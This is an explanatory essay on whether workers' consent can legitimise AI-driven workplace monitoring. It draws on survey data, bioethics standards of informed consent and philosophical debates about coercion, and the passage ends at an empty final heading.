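# Can employee consent legitimise AI-driven workplace monitoring?

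## What is AI-driven monitoring, and where does consent come in?

AI-driven monitoring at work means collecting data on workers with devices or software and using artificial intelligence to identify them, score them or draw conclusions about them. The tools range from fingerprint clocks at a factory gate to programs that log typing on an office laptop. They overlap with algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, evaluate, reward or discipline workers, or to recommend that a manager do so. Employers who install such tools often ask workers to agree first, by signing a form or clicking a button. Lawyers, regulators and philosophers disagree about how much that agreement is worth, because the employer asking for it also decides who keeps a job and what the job pays.

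### From sensor to decision

In most of these tools, a sensor records something about the worker, and software turns the recording into a measurement. A rule or a trained model then draws a conclusion from the measurement, and a manager or another program acts on it.

The fingerprint clock is the simplest example. A worker presses a finger on a scanner, and the software finds distinctive points in the skin, such as places where a ridge ends or splits in two. It stores the positions of those points as a string of numbers, called a template, usually without keeping the picture. At the next shift, the clock makes a new template and scores how closely it matches the stored one. If the score passes a threshold, the clock enters the time in the payroll record. The template is biometric data, a measurement of the body that can identify a person, and a worker whose template leaks can't replace her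 fingerprint as she could a badge. However, the match shows only that the person clocking in is the one who enrolled.

A driver camera goes further because it infers a state of mind, not only an identity. It sits on the dashboard and films the driver's face, typically under infrared light so that it works at night. Software tracks the driver's eyelids, gaze and head angle. One long-established measure is the share of time, over a minute or so, in which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. When that share passes a limit, an alarm sounds in the cab. Some systems also send a clip to the fleet manager, who may coach the driver, take him off the road or put the clip in his file. The system infers drowsiness from eyelid measurements, and the inference can be wrong.

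Desktop software measures effort by a similar proxy. It logs keystrokes, mouse movements and the program in the active window, and some products take screenshots. An administrator labels some applications as productive, the software adds up the minutes spent in them, and a manager sees a daily activity score. An employee who spends an hour reading a contract on paper will look idle.

Speech is a newer target of monitoring. According to KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026), Burger King announced that year that it was rolling out Patty, a chatbot inside employees' headsets. Patty tracks whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you", and warns staff when a soda fountain is running low. Such a tool has to turn speech into text and check the text for the expected phrases.

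The decisions employers make with monitoring data usually matter most to workers. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) describes employers using algorithms to allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend discipline. The technology behind such decisions can be simple. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), pharmacist Lannie Duong describes an employer that tracked the length of her calls and appointments, then questioned in her performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient. She often worked through interpreters, which a count of minutes does not show. None of this tracking requires AI, but AI now lets employers also score tone of voice, alertness or the content of a conversation, which once took a supervisor in the room.

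### How common it is

Survey results depend heavily on whom the survey asks and what it counts. On 14 October 2026 the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, one of its regular polls, covering small and medium-sized companies and "mid-caps", the next size up. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of the companies already use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. The 42% includes firms whose only AI tool answers customers' questions, so it doesn't measure how many use AI for monitoring.

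The poll's figure for monitoring performance and productivity is 36%, but press accounts differ on whether that is a share of all the enterprises interviewed (EUbusiness) or only of those that already use the tools (The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 2026). The second version fits the other results better, because 47% named customer service in the same list, while only 42% of all the companies use the tools at all. On that reading, roughly 15% of the companies surveyed monitor performance this way. Companies also reported that people still take most decisions, with only 2% of decisions fully automated.

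The best comparison between the United States and Europe comes from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), a survey report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries. According to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026), mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in six countries answered the survey between June and August 2024 for workplaces of 20 or more people. The OECD asked them about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

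| Share of firms using software for | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 uses | 90% | 79% |
| Any kind of monitoring | 90% | 67% |
| Tracking the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |

The top row shows similar adoption on both sides of the Atlantic, but the lower rows show that firms use the tools very differently. A French firm with a program for drawing up rotas counts as an adopter, and so does an American firm that times its workers, analyses their calls and penalises the slow ones. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. Stan attributes the gap to law. In its own summary, the OECD is more cautious about why firms avoid the more intrusive tools, and mentions the attitudes of firms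 and workers and the habit of consulting staff alongside regulation. It also notes that the tools need not involve AI, and its definition even covers collecting data on workers without processing it. The 90% figure is therefore best read as an upper bound on AI-driven monitoring, and possibly a very loose one.

Surveys of workers produce lower figures for performance monitoring than surveys of managers. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, found that 19% of EU employees say a computer program monitors their performance. The figure comes from a 2024 survey based on more than 36,600 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. Simple timekeeping is much more widespread. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe*,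 drew on telephone interviews with 70,316 people across the EU in late 2024 and early 2025. They found that employers digitally monitor the working hours of 37% of workers and the entry and exit of 36%. The gap between worker and manager surveys probably exists partly because workers can report only the monitoring they know about, while a manager may say yes for a whole firm when a single department uses the tool.

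Some workers are monitored more than others. *Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, by Mac, Yelin and colleagues, used a survey of 4,014 Californians from November 2022 to May 2023. Among those who had worked recently, 38% agreed that the person or business they work for keeps track of how quickly they complete tasks. This figure may include tracking without AI, such as by a supervisor with a stopwatch. The share was 53% in manual and skilled trades and 28% in management, business, technical and legal jobs. It was 57% among people who could not keep their current job as long as they wished, against 27% among those with a single permanent, full-time, daytime job. Monitoring is close to the norm for people who find their work through online platforms in Europe. WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026) describes a survey in which three-quarters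 of them reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens. The question of consent therefore arises most often for people who would find it hard to turn the job down.

### Why employers monitor

Employers have real reasons for monitoring workers, and some are legal duties. A fingerprint clock stops one worker from clocking in for an absent friend, which protects the payroll and keeps honest colleagues from being suspected. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states must require employers to have a system for measuring each worker's daily hours, so some of the timekeeping that European workers report is legally required, though the ruling doesn't call for fingerprints. Eurofound notes that regulatory compliance may drive the use of these tools in finance and transport. A bank that logs who opens client accounts can trace a fraud or a leak. A drowsy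 lorry driver endangers people in other cars, so they have an interest in the dashboard camera even if the driver objects to it.

Checking performance is the most disputed reason for monitoring, but it isn't a bad one in itself. An employer pays for work and may check that it gets done, and a consistent measure can be fairer than a supervisor's hunch. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said the software had improved their decisions, but nearly two-thirds of managers using it reported at least one problem, most often that nobody was clearly accountable for wrong decisions. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told the Associated Press that many employers use the tools openly and involve employee boards in reviewing them, while others rank and score workers without their knowledge.

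These reasons complicate the role of consent. If a camera is justified because it prevents crashes, it seems justified whether or not the driver agrees, so consent adds little. Monitoring has to be justified by consent when the employer's other reasons are not enough, as when a shop wants to score how cheerful its cashiers sound.

### Four things called consent

Employers use the word "consent" for at least four different arrangements. A good way to tell them apart is by what happens when a worker does not consent.

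A job applicant who refuses a monitoring clause in the employment contract does not get the job, because she can't strike it out and keep the pay, hours and other terms. The clause typically allows the employer to monitor staff in line with company policy, which may change after she has signed.

A signed release is a separate document about a particular practice. Illinois requires one before a private employer collects fingerprints or face scans. The employer must state in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get the worker's signature. The worker therefore learns much more than she would from a contract clause. But the Illinois statute expressly allows an employer to make the release a condition of employment, so she can still lose the job if she refuses.

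A worker's click acknowledging a monitoring notice is evidence that she received it, not that she agreed to the monitoring, even if the button reads "I accept". New York State, for example, has since 2022 required private employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to notify new employees in writing and obtain their acknowledgement. Employers do not have to ask for permission under this rule, so a worker's objection has no effect under it.

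Under a free opt-in, monitoring starts only if the employee agrees, and she keeps the same job on the same terms if she refuses. For a fingerprint clock, this means a badge or code works just as well, and she can go back to it later. Of the four arrangements, only this one provides for the voluntary and informed agreement that doctors seek from patients. But an opt-in can be free only on paper if a supervisor keeps a list of who declined.

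### Two meanings of "legitimise"

Whether consent can legitimise monitoring is both a legal and a moral question. Legally, consent legitimises monitoring when it satisfies a rule that would otherwise make the monitoring unlawful. What satisfies the rule varies by jurisdiction. An Illinois employer needs a signature, while European data protection law treats consent as one of several possible lawful bases. Morally, consent legitimises monitoring when it makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the worker, much as an invitation turns a trespasser into a guest.

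Suppose a warehouse in Illinois replaces its badges with fingerprint clocks. A packer asks to keep her badge, which still works. Her supervisor hands her a correctly drafted release and tells her that anyone who hasn't signed by noon will be fired. She has rent to pay, so she signs. The company may now lawfully take her fingerprint if the rest of its paperwork is in order. It is much harder to believe that she has given it moral permission, since her signature shows only that she would rather be scanned than dismissed.

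Suppose instead that workers can freely choose between badges and the scanner. The packer keeps losing her badge, so she asks the manager how the scanner works, gets a full and honest answer, and asks him to enrol her. He does, but forgets to have her sign the form. He does not seem to have wronged her, yet the company has broken the statute, and a court could award her damages for the missing signature.

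## What does bioethics require for consent to be valid?

Medicine has cases like those of the two packers, one of whom signed without giving moral permission while the other gave permission without signing. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) describe Carol, a 19-year-old student who agrees, after detailed talks with the surgeons, to give a kidney to her injured twin. The decision is clearly her own, but nobody under 21 can consent to surgery in her state, and her parents sue. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient who signed it did not.

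Faden and Beauchamp conclude that "informed consent" has two meanings. In the first, a person autonomously authorises what someone else is about to do. In the second, which they call effective consent, the agreement satisfies an institution's rules. They use the first as the benchmark for the second, so consent rules are better, other things being equal, if they recognise more autonomous authorisations and accept fewer signatures given without one. An Illinois fingerprint release is designed to be effective consent, but whether it is also an autonomous authorisation depends on how the employer obtains it.

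### Where the standard comes from

The standard for valid consent grew out of abuses in research. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and their judgment set out the principles that became *The Nuremberg Code*. The first principle makes voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The person must have legal capacity, know enough to make an enlightened decision, and be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice". This last condition makes the person's circumstances part of the test, along with her state of mind.

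The main American statement is the Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*. A national commission wrote it with cases such as the Tuskegee study in mind, where researchers withheld effective treatment from poor black men to keep observing untreated syphilis. The commission drew a requirement from each of three principles and did not intend consent to be sufficient on its own. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice requires a fair choice of subjects.

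Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into five elements: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the consent itself, which Faden and Beauchamp analyse as authorisation.

### Competence, disclosure and understanding

Competence is the ability to perform a particular task, in this case deciding about the scan. Faden and Beauchamp describe it as a gatekeeper, since people decide for themselves unless they fall below some threshold, when someone else may have to decide for them. Almost any adult whom a warehouse would hire is competent to decide about a fingerprint form. The packer's difficulty is more like that of the prisoners, soldiers and dependent people whom the philosopher Onora O'Neill discusses in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003). They often have ordinary capacities to consent but cannot refuse, and this undermines any consent they give.

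Disclosure concerns what the packer has been told. The Belmont Report lists more items for research than the Illinois statute does for releases. Its list includes the risks, the expected benefits, a chance to ask questions and the right to withdraw at any time. An equivalent list for the packer would mention that her fingerprint template could leak and that the scanner may sometimes fail to recognise her finger. The commission also thought that research subjects might need more information than patients, because a volunteer takes risks she has no medical need to take. The packer resembles the volunteer because the scan mainly serves the payroll.

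Disclosure isn't strictly necessary, though. Faden and Beauchamp point out that a physician undergoing a procedure may already know everything relevant. A technician who installs fingerprint clocks could likewise give well-informed consent without reading the consent form.

Valid consent also requires workers to understand what the form tells them, and most are not technicians. The Belmont Report warns against presenting information too fast or leaving too little time for thought and questions. It makes investigators responsible for checking that subjects have understood, if necessary with an oral or written test, and this duty grows with the risk. A rushed induction easily fails this standard when the release is one form among many, a supervisor is waiting, and nobody checks whether the packer understands what a template is. Employers can check understanding, as they do with the test at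 the end of forklift training.

Hospitals, like employers, often fall short of this demanding standard. Faden and Beauchamp report that some health professionals say "consenting the patient" when they mean getting a signature. In one survey they cite, 21% of the American public had no understanding of the term "informed consent".

### Voluntariness and authorisation

The Belmont Report distinguishes coercion from undue influence, either of which can make consent involuntary. Coercion is an overt threat of harm, made intentionally to get someone to comply. Undue influence is the offer of an excessive or improper reward, or some other improper overture, for the same purpose. A supervisor who tells the packer to sign by noon or lose her job is coercing her by this definition. A manager who offers her a large bonus for enrolling, knowing that she is behind on her rent, may be unduly influencing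 her, because an ordinarily acceptable inducement can become improper when the person is especially vulnerable.

The commission admitted that nobody can state precisely where persuasion ends and undue influence begins. It also counted a threat to withdraw health services as undue influence, although this looks like coercion by its own definition. It was clearer that unjustifiable pressure usually comes from people in authority, especially when they can impose sanctions.

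A more exact test comes from Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, who base their model on the law of informed consent. On their account, a decision is involuntary only if an influence on it meets four conditions:

- It is external, so the person's own fear or confusion does not count.
- It is intentional, meaning that someone acts deliberately to affect the choice.
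- It is illegitimate, because generally accepted moral norms give that person no right to act in this way.
- It causes the decision.

The packer's rent does not meet the second condition. Poverty, a lack of alternatives and workplace culture can profoundly shape a choice, but except perhaps in extraordinary cases they do not make it involuntary. Appelbaum and colleagues argue that otherwise no poor person or employee of an academic medical centre could ever decide voluntarily whether to join a study. This is a good argument against the view that a power imbalance alone invalidates consent. But they add that hierarchies can make deliberate pressure easier to apply and harder to detect.

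The supervisor's noon deadline is external and intentional, and it causes the packer's decision if she would otherwise have kept her badge. If she wanted the scanner anyway, she consents voluntarily on this model, however badly the supervisor behaved. If the deadline did cause her decision, whether she consents voluntarily depends on whether the deadline is legitimate. Appelbaum and colleagues think that a spouse may have the right to threaten to leave unless a partner gets treatment by joining a study. A doctor may not threaten to stop treating a patient who declines to join one, because the doctor owes loyalty to the patient's interests. The model doesn't determine whether an employer is more like the spouse or the doctor, because it presupposes norms about who may demand what, and philosophers who write about threats and offers disagree about those norms.

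Real cases are also less clear-cut than the model. The same researchers interviewed 88 clinical trial participants, including a 36-year-old man whose boss had suggested that he join a study of treatment for substance abuse. He rated both the pressure and its unfairness at five out of ten. He also said that half of his motivation was his own, and that he was extremely pleased to be in the study. Other people feel pressure that nobody has applied, as when a patient wrongly believes that a doctor will be angry if they refuse. Such a choice may be legally voluntary, but Appelbaum and colleagues still regard it as an ethical problem and suggest that investigators correct the mistake before they obtain consent. A manager who doesn't mind whether the packer uses a badge should therefore tell her so before she signs.

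Even a packer who feels no pressure to agree to monitoring may not have authorised it. To authorise something is to knowingly give another person the right to do it and accept some responsibility for the result. Faden and Beauchamp imagine John, a patient who goes along with a treatment plan because his doctor ordered it. He submits without using his own authority to give permission. Authorisation is unusually hard at work because a new employee has just agreed to follow reasonable instructions, and a request to sign a consent form sounds like one of them. If it never occurs to the packer that she could refuse, she has complied without giving permission.

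### When employers study their own staff

Research ethics already deals with people in nearly the packer's position, because hospitals and other organisations often run studies on their own employees. The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), published by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), lists workers at research sites as potentially vulnerable, alongside medical students, laboratory staff, soldiers and police. They may agree because they expect better treatment if they take part or fear retaliation if they refuse, and the guidelines apply whether or not the fear is justified. "Vulnerable" here refers to a subordinate's position, not her intelligence. CIOMS avoids labelling whole classes of people as vulnerable and tells ethics committees not to exclude people on the basis of stereotypes. It requires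 researchers to explain in the study plan how they will prevent anyone from forcing subordinates to take part.

American federal rules do not specifically address employees as research subjects, so institutions write their own policies. Owens, Anderson and colleagues (2024) found in *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling "Invested Parties" in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* that the publicly available policies vary and are often vague. Some discourage enrolling employees. Others allow it on conditions, such as that participation is not required for employment or that a direct supervisor does not do the recruiting. Some also require extra confidentiality protections.

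An Irish study of public health staff, *A snapshot on a journey from frustration to readiness* (2024), shows how far researchers can take these protections. Because a senior co-worker of the participants led the study, an outside researcher handled all contact with them. The insiders did not learn who had taken part and saw only anonymised, aggregated data. In an American health system's study of its own weight programme, *Pragmatic Evaluation of a Health System-Based Employee Weight Management Program* (2021), the researchers told employees that taking part would not affect their relationship with their employer and that their individual responses would not be shared.

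Such protections can fail for ordinary reasons. In a Norwegian study of care workers, *Training social care staff in promoting self-determination and nutritional health* (2026), the researchers needed unit managers to help with recruitment. Staff took part during working hours or received credit for a day off, which made it hard for them to hide their participation from their managers.

A fingerprint clock has the same problem every morning, because anyone at the gate can see who still uses a badge. Withholding results from the employer is even harder, since a manager usually wants an activity score to see which employee is slow. But it works for some tools, such as a drowsiness alarm that can wake a driver without sending anything to the fleet manager.

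### Review before consent, and the right to leave

A study can be unethical even if every participant gives valid consent. A review committee (in the US, an institutional review board) must first judge the study itself. Under the Belmont principles, the committee considers whether the design is sound, whether the research needs human subjects at all, whether the risks are limited to those necessary for the study's aim, and whether the likely benefits justify the remaining risks. In the framework that Owens and colleagues use, informed consent is one of seven criteria. The others are the study's value, its scientific validity, fair selection of subjects, a favourable balance of risk and benefit, independent review, and respect for participants.

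Participants may also leave at any time, and the rules on payment protect this right. CIOMS requires researchers to pay people who drop out in proportion to what they completed, and forbids withholding most of the payment until the end to keep unwilling participants in the study.

Workplace monitoring usually has neither independent review nor a free right to withdraw. An employer can often switch on an activity tracker without asking any independent body whether keystrokes are a good measure of effort. A worker who later changes her mind may have to leave her job to avoid being monitored. A review committee would probably approve a fingerprint clock if workers could use a badge instead. It would have harder questions for a shop that wanted to score its cashiers' cheerfulness, and would first ask whether the score measures cheerfulness at all.

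Not all research needs approval from an ethics board. Dutch law did not require it for *The Prognostic Value of the Work Ability Index for Sickness Absence* (2015), a questionnaire study of office workers invited by their company's human resources department. The organisers still promised not to share individual results with the employer.

### Does the analogy hold?

Consent outside medicine and research differs mostly in name, though an employer could fairly object that a time clock is neither an operation nor a drug trial. Faden and Beauchamp keep the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, and note that people who write contracts and leases usually speak of "express written consent". O'Neill observes that even buying a train ticket is ethically acceptable only if the parties take part willingly and know what they are doing.

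A better objection for employers is that they have a legitimate claim to supervise. A surgeon has no right to cut a patient without permission, but an employer who pays for a shift is entitled to know whether it has started. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill's book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) helps explain the difference. According to a review of it, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), they argue that doctors need consent because their proposed actions would otherwise breach an obligation, such as the obligation not to cut people. The patient waives that obligation for a particular purpose. Open-heart surgery therefore needs a different standard of consent from taking a pulse.

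If consent works by waiving an obligation, an employer who only records when a shift starts has no reason to ask for the worker's consent, because there is no obligation for her to waive. Her consent does matter when the employer takes her fingerprint, and matters more when it infers her mood from her voice. A waiver also covers only the obligations she agrees to waive. A packer who lets the company scan her finger has not released it from its duties to keep the fingerprint template safe and to pay her for every hour.

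O'Neill calls consent "one tip of the ethical iceberg". Surgery without a medical purpose can be wrong even if the patient agrees to it, and some policies cannot depend on individual choice. A city can't adjust the purity of its water to suit each resident. Similarly, a camera over a warehouse gate can't film only the workers who agreed to it, so the employer needs a justification other than individual consent.

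Some bioethicists also think that autonomous authorisation is too demanding a standard, even for research. In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), Miller and Wertheimer propose asking, roughly, whether the person seeking consent treated the other fairly and responded reasonably to what she appeared to agree to. This would protect an honest manager who gave a careful explanation that a daydreaming packer didn't take in, but it would hardly help the supervisor with the noon deadline.

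The objections show that not all monitoring needs hospital-style consent. But they don't undermine O'Neill's own reason for valuing consent, which is that it assures us nobody has deceived or coerced the person, and an employer can do both. She proposes two practical checks: people should be able to get more information whenever they want it, and to withdraw their consent where possible. A badge that still works lets the packer withdraw consent.

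The consequences of refusal also differ, and the objections don't affect this difference. A patient who refuses surgery goes without the surgery, and O'Neill notes that someone who refuses to join a study loses only her place in it. If the packer refuses the scan and the company fires her, she loses her wages even though she refused only the scan.

Employers have a duty to inform workers even when they do not need consent. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent*, a 2025 paper, argues that telling people they are in a study shows them respect even when researchers do not need their consent, partly because many people want to know. By the same reasoning, an employer that may record shift times without asking should still tell workers that it does so.

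The case for outside review also holds, and it is strongest where workers are least able to refuse. One protection CIOMS suggests for vulnerable people is to allow no more than minimal risk in procedures that offer them no benefit. A committee can enforce that limit without judging how freely each person consented.

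## Does an employer's power make consent involuntary?

An employer's power can make consent involuntary, but philosophers disagree about whether it does so whenever a job depends on the answer. A supervisor who tells a packer to sign a fingerprint release by noon or be fired deliberately pressures her, and the open question is whether he has any right to. Many employers instead include the release with the other hiring papers, and everyone signs. Critics argue that the employer's control over pay makes even this consent involuntary. Defenders of freedom of contract reply that a condition attached to a job is simply part of the offer.

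### Signing as submission

Critics argue that a worker who can't easily refuse monitoring submits to it without giving permission, like a patient who goes along with a treatment because his doctor ordered it. A warehouse packer who refuses a scanner may lose her income, and she can't bargain over it because the warehouse won't run a separate timekeeping system for one person. She would therefore sign whether she liked the scanner, put up with it or hated it.

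The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes this power in *Private Government* (2017). By "government" she means any authority that can give orders and punish disobedience, which includes employers as well as states. A government is private when the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. Anderson thinks most American workplaces fit this description. Workers who take a job accept the default employment contract, set by law, which lets an employer fire them for almost any reason. Few negotiate over how far the employer's authority extends. Anderson compares this contract to coverture, the old law under which a woman lost the right to own property when she married. Women's choice to marry did not justify those terms.

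Anderson draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree if she lives under someone's unchecked power, even if he never uses it. Republicans call this condition domination. *Are Markets Coercive?* (Zwolinski, 2026) summarises Philip Pettit's version, in which one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity. Suppose the packer has a kind manager who has never fired anyone for refusing a scan. He still could, and a harsher manager may replace him. She therefore has reason to sign, and to look cheerful about it, although nobody has threatened her.

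An employer's domination of a worker is a good reason to distrust her signature, but a weaker reason to call it void. The packer who kept losing her badge and asked to enrol works under the same unchecked power, yet she does want the scanner. Anderson proposes checks on employers, such as legal rights and a voice for workers, rather than a rule that cancels whatever workers sign. She also accepts that large-scale production needs managers with open-ended authority. That need could justify a clock at the gate, but hardly an app that keeps tracking the packer after she goes home.

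### The freedom-of-contract reply

The warehouse's offer gives an applicant a new option without removing any. She can still look for work elsewhere or stay unemployed, and she can now also take a job with a scanner. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick put this argument in general form in 1974, in a passage Scott Anderson quotes in his encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers*. Nozick argued that when other people's actions limit someone's choices, whether she acts voluntarily depends on whether they had the right to act as they did. On this view, if the warehouse has the right not to hire her, she accepts its terms voluntarily, however poor her other prospects.

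Hard choices can also be valid ones. A cancer patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative, but nobody concludes that the surgeon operates without consent. Overriding a worker's hard choice looks paternalistic and may not help her. If a ban on fingerprint scanners leads a warehouse to lower its wages, a packer who would happily have traded her fingerprint for the money loses that option. The economist Daniel Klein goes further in Cato Unbound's *Economics and the Distinction between Voluntary and Coercive Action* (2007), arguing that a minimum wage law is itself coercive because it threatens force against people for making an exchange that both sides accept. More than half of the 95 people who answered his survey disagreed that the law was coercive in any significant sense. Klein replied that everyone would call it coercion if a neighbour imposed the same rule.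 His reasoning would also apply to a ban on monitoring terms.

Nozick's test is circular. As Zwolinski explains, if "voluntary" just means that nobody violated anyone's rights, then calling a market exchange voluntary assumes that the existing rights are fair. Applying the test to monitoring assumes that the employer had a right to demand the scan, which is what is in dispute. Olsaretti (2009), in *The free market, force and choice*, also rejects Nozick's definition as implausible. She holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. According to Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, Olsaretti thinks libertarians who take voluntariness seriously should give up on unregulated markets.

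Her test fits the packer with rent to pay, but it also fits the cancer patient, whose consent is valid. It seems to matter who is responsible for the bad alternative. The surgeon didn't cause the tumour, but the supervisor decides whether the packer keeps her job.

Workers' freedom to leave also does little to settle whether their consent is voluntary. Arnet (2026), in *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor*, points out that one could defend almost any practice by saying that workers can find another job. A slow labour market or industry-wide monitoring may stop them from doing so.

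### Threat or offer?

On most accounts of coercion, threats coerce and offers don't. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, while an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she accepts. Both definitions need a baseline against which to judge whether she is worse or better off, so whether a monitoring term counts as coercive depends heavily on which baseline one picks.

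In 1969 Robert Nozick proposed the "normal and expected course of events" as the baseline for telling threats from offers. A university handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they expected to be, but has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt preferred a "subtraction baseline", which is roughly how things would stand if the person making the proposal were not involved. Alan Wertheimer's best-known baseline is moral, namely how things would stand if everyone acted as they should.

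| Baseline | Applicant told "no scan, no job" | Employee told "sign or leave" |
|---|---|---|
| What normally happens (Nozick) | Offer, since she had no job here | Threat, since she expected to keep her job and her badge |
| Life without the proposer (Frankfurt) | Offer | Poorer offer, since without this employer she has no job |
| What morality requires (Wertheimer) | Offer, unless applicants have a moral claim to be hired without a scan | Threat if she has a moral claim to keep the job on the old terms |

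The applicant almost always counts as receiving an offer. The employee's position is much less clear, and the comparison with the merchant is weakest there. Customers can usually change shops in an afternoon, but an employee who quits may go weeks without pay. Elizabeth Anderson notes that employees who quit in the United States often lose unemployment insurance as well.

AI makes the employee's position more common, because employers can add new monitoring to equipment that people already use. Arnet reports that Meta began extensive monitoring of its employees' computer activity in April 2026 to help train AI agents. After employees objected, it introduced some limits, including 30-minute breaks from surveillance. Someone who joined Meta years earlier could not have considered this monitoring when she took the job.

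Some new hires are in a position more like an employee's than an applicant's. A packer might accept a job, give notice at her old one, and not see the fingerprint release until her first morning. If she refuses to sign, she is worse off than before the warehouse approached her. The employer could avoid this by mentioning the scanner in the job advertisement.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought different baselines useful for different issues. If the issue is moral permission, his moral baseline seems the natural choice. On that baseline, coercion means getting someone's agreement by threatening to leave her worse off than she is entitled to be. But we then have to ask again whether a reliable packer is entitled to keep her job without giving her fingerprint. She has no such legal entitlement in Illinois, where the law lets employers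 insist on the release. That doesn't settle whether she is morally entitled to keep her job, since people who object to such releases also object to the law.

Philosophers have tried to identify coercion without answering such moral questions first. Zimmerman (1981), in an article also called *Coercive Wage Offers*, argued that a wage offer is coercive if capitalists prevent workers from having a different, feasible starting point that the workers would strongly prefer. A warehouse that could easily keep its badges but refuses to would seem to meet this test. But, as Scott Anderson recounts, Lawrence Alexander replied that capitalists could also give away all their capital, which workers would presumably prefer. Practically every wage offer would then be coercive, and calling an offer coercive would no longer distinguish bad offers from acceptable ones.

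Zwolinski finds the same fault in the legal scholar Robert Hale, who argued in 1923 that property is coercive because the state enforces an owner's right to exclude others. By that logic, a person who declines to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. Zwolinski proposes accepting that markets involve coercion in this thin sense and then asking how much it matters. The answer depends on how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one person controls another. He applies this test to arbitration clauses, which employees must sign as a condition of employment and which remove their access to a jury trial.

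A monitoring release works the same way. A fingerprint scan at one warehouse among twenty matters less than a tool that scores workers' moods at the only large employer in town. Each employer that adopts a tool also leaves workers with fewer places to go. Looking at one worker's options at a time can also mislead. Scott Anderson cites G. A. Cohen's argument that each worker may be free to escape bad conditions even though workers are unfree to do so as a group. If the last warehouse that still uses badges has ten vacancies, any one packer in town could move there, but only ten could in total. Zwolinski's approach raises better questions than checking only for threats, though it gives no threshold at which consent fails.

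### What a signature shows

A worker's signature may reveal little about how much she minds being monitored. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warehouse packer earns $800 a week and would need eight weeks to find a similar job if she left. If refusing the scan means leaving, it would cost her $6,400, ignoring benefits and savings. She will sign if a one-off payment of less than $6,400 would make up for the scan. Her signature therefore shows only that she minds the scan less than losing $6,400, and she would sign the same form whether the payment needed was $20 or $6,000.

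Suppose that 30 of the packers prefer the scanner because they keep losing their badges. Of the others, 40 would each need $400 to make up for having to use it, 25 would each need $3,000 and five would each need $10,000.

| What a packer loses by refusing | Packers who sign | What each signature shows |
|---|---|---|
| Her job ($6,400) | 95 | She minds the scan less than losing $6,400 |
| Some overtime ($500) | 70 | She minds the scan less than losing $500 |
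| Nothing, because a PIN works just as well | 30 | She prefers the scanner |

If staff would lose their jobs by refusing the scanner, the manager can report that 95 out of 100 consented. But 65 of those 95 would rather not be scanned, and compensating them would take $400 each for 40 of them and $3,000 each for the other 25, or $91,000 in total. If the scanner saves the company $20,000 in false time claims, it costs these workers more than four times what it saves. They still sign because they are comparing the whole job with unemployment. If they could use a PIN instead at no cost to themselves, they would be deciding only whether to accept the scanner.

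Defenders of free contract can reasonably reply that competition limits an employer's power. A rival that kept badges instead of adopting the scanner could hire the same packers for slightly less, so competition should lead employers to drop any term whose harm to workers outweighs its savings. This argument holds if applicants learn about the scanner before they accept the job and can easily move to another employer. But when moving costs a worker $6,400, an employer can impose a good deal of unwanted monitoring before anyone leaves.

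The number of packers who enrol can't show whether the employer threatened them. Suppose the PIN is available and the company pays a $500 bonus for enrolling. Seventy sign: the 30 who like the scanner and the 40 who would accept it for $400. If the company instead takes $500 of overtime away from those who refuse, the same 70 sign. The bonus looks like an offer and the lost overtime like a threat, but the difference depends on whether the packers were entitled to expect the overtime. Philosophers call proposals that combine the two "throffers", as when a supervisor promises day shifts to those who enrol and nights to those who don't. Scott Anderson notes that theorists attribute any coercive force throffers have mainly to the threat.

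### When other people's consent changes yours

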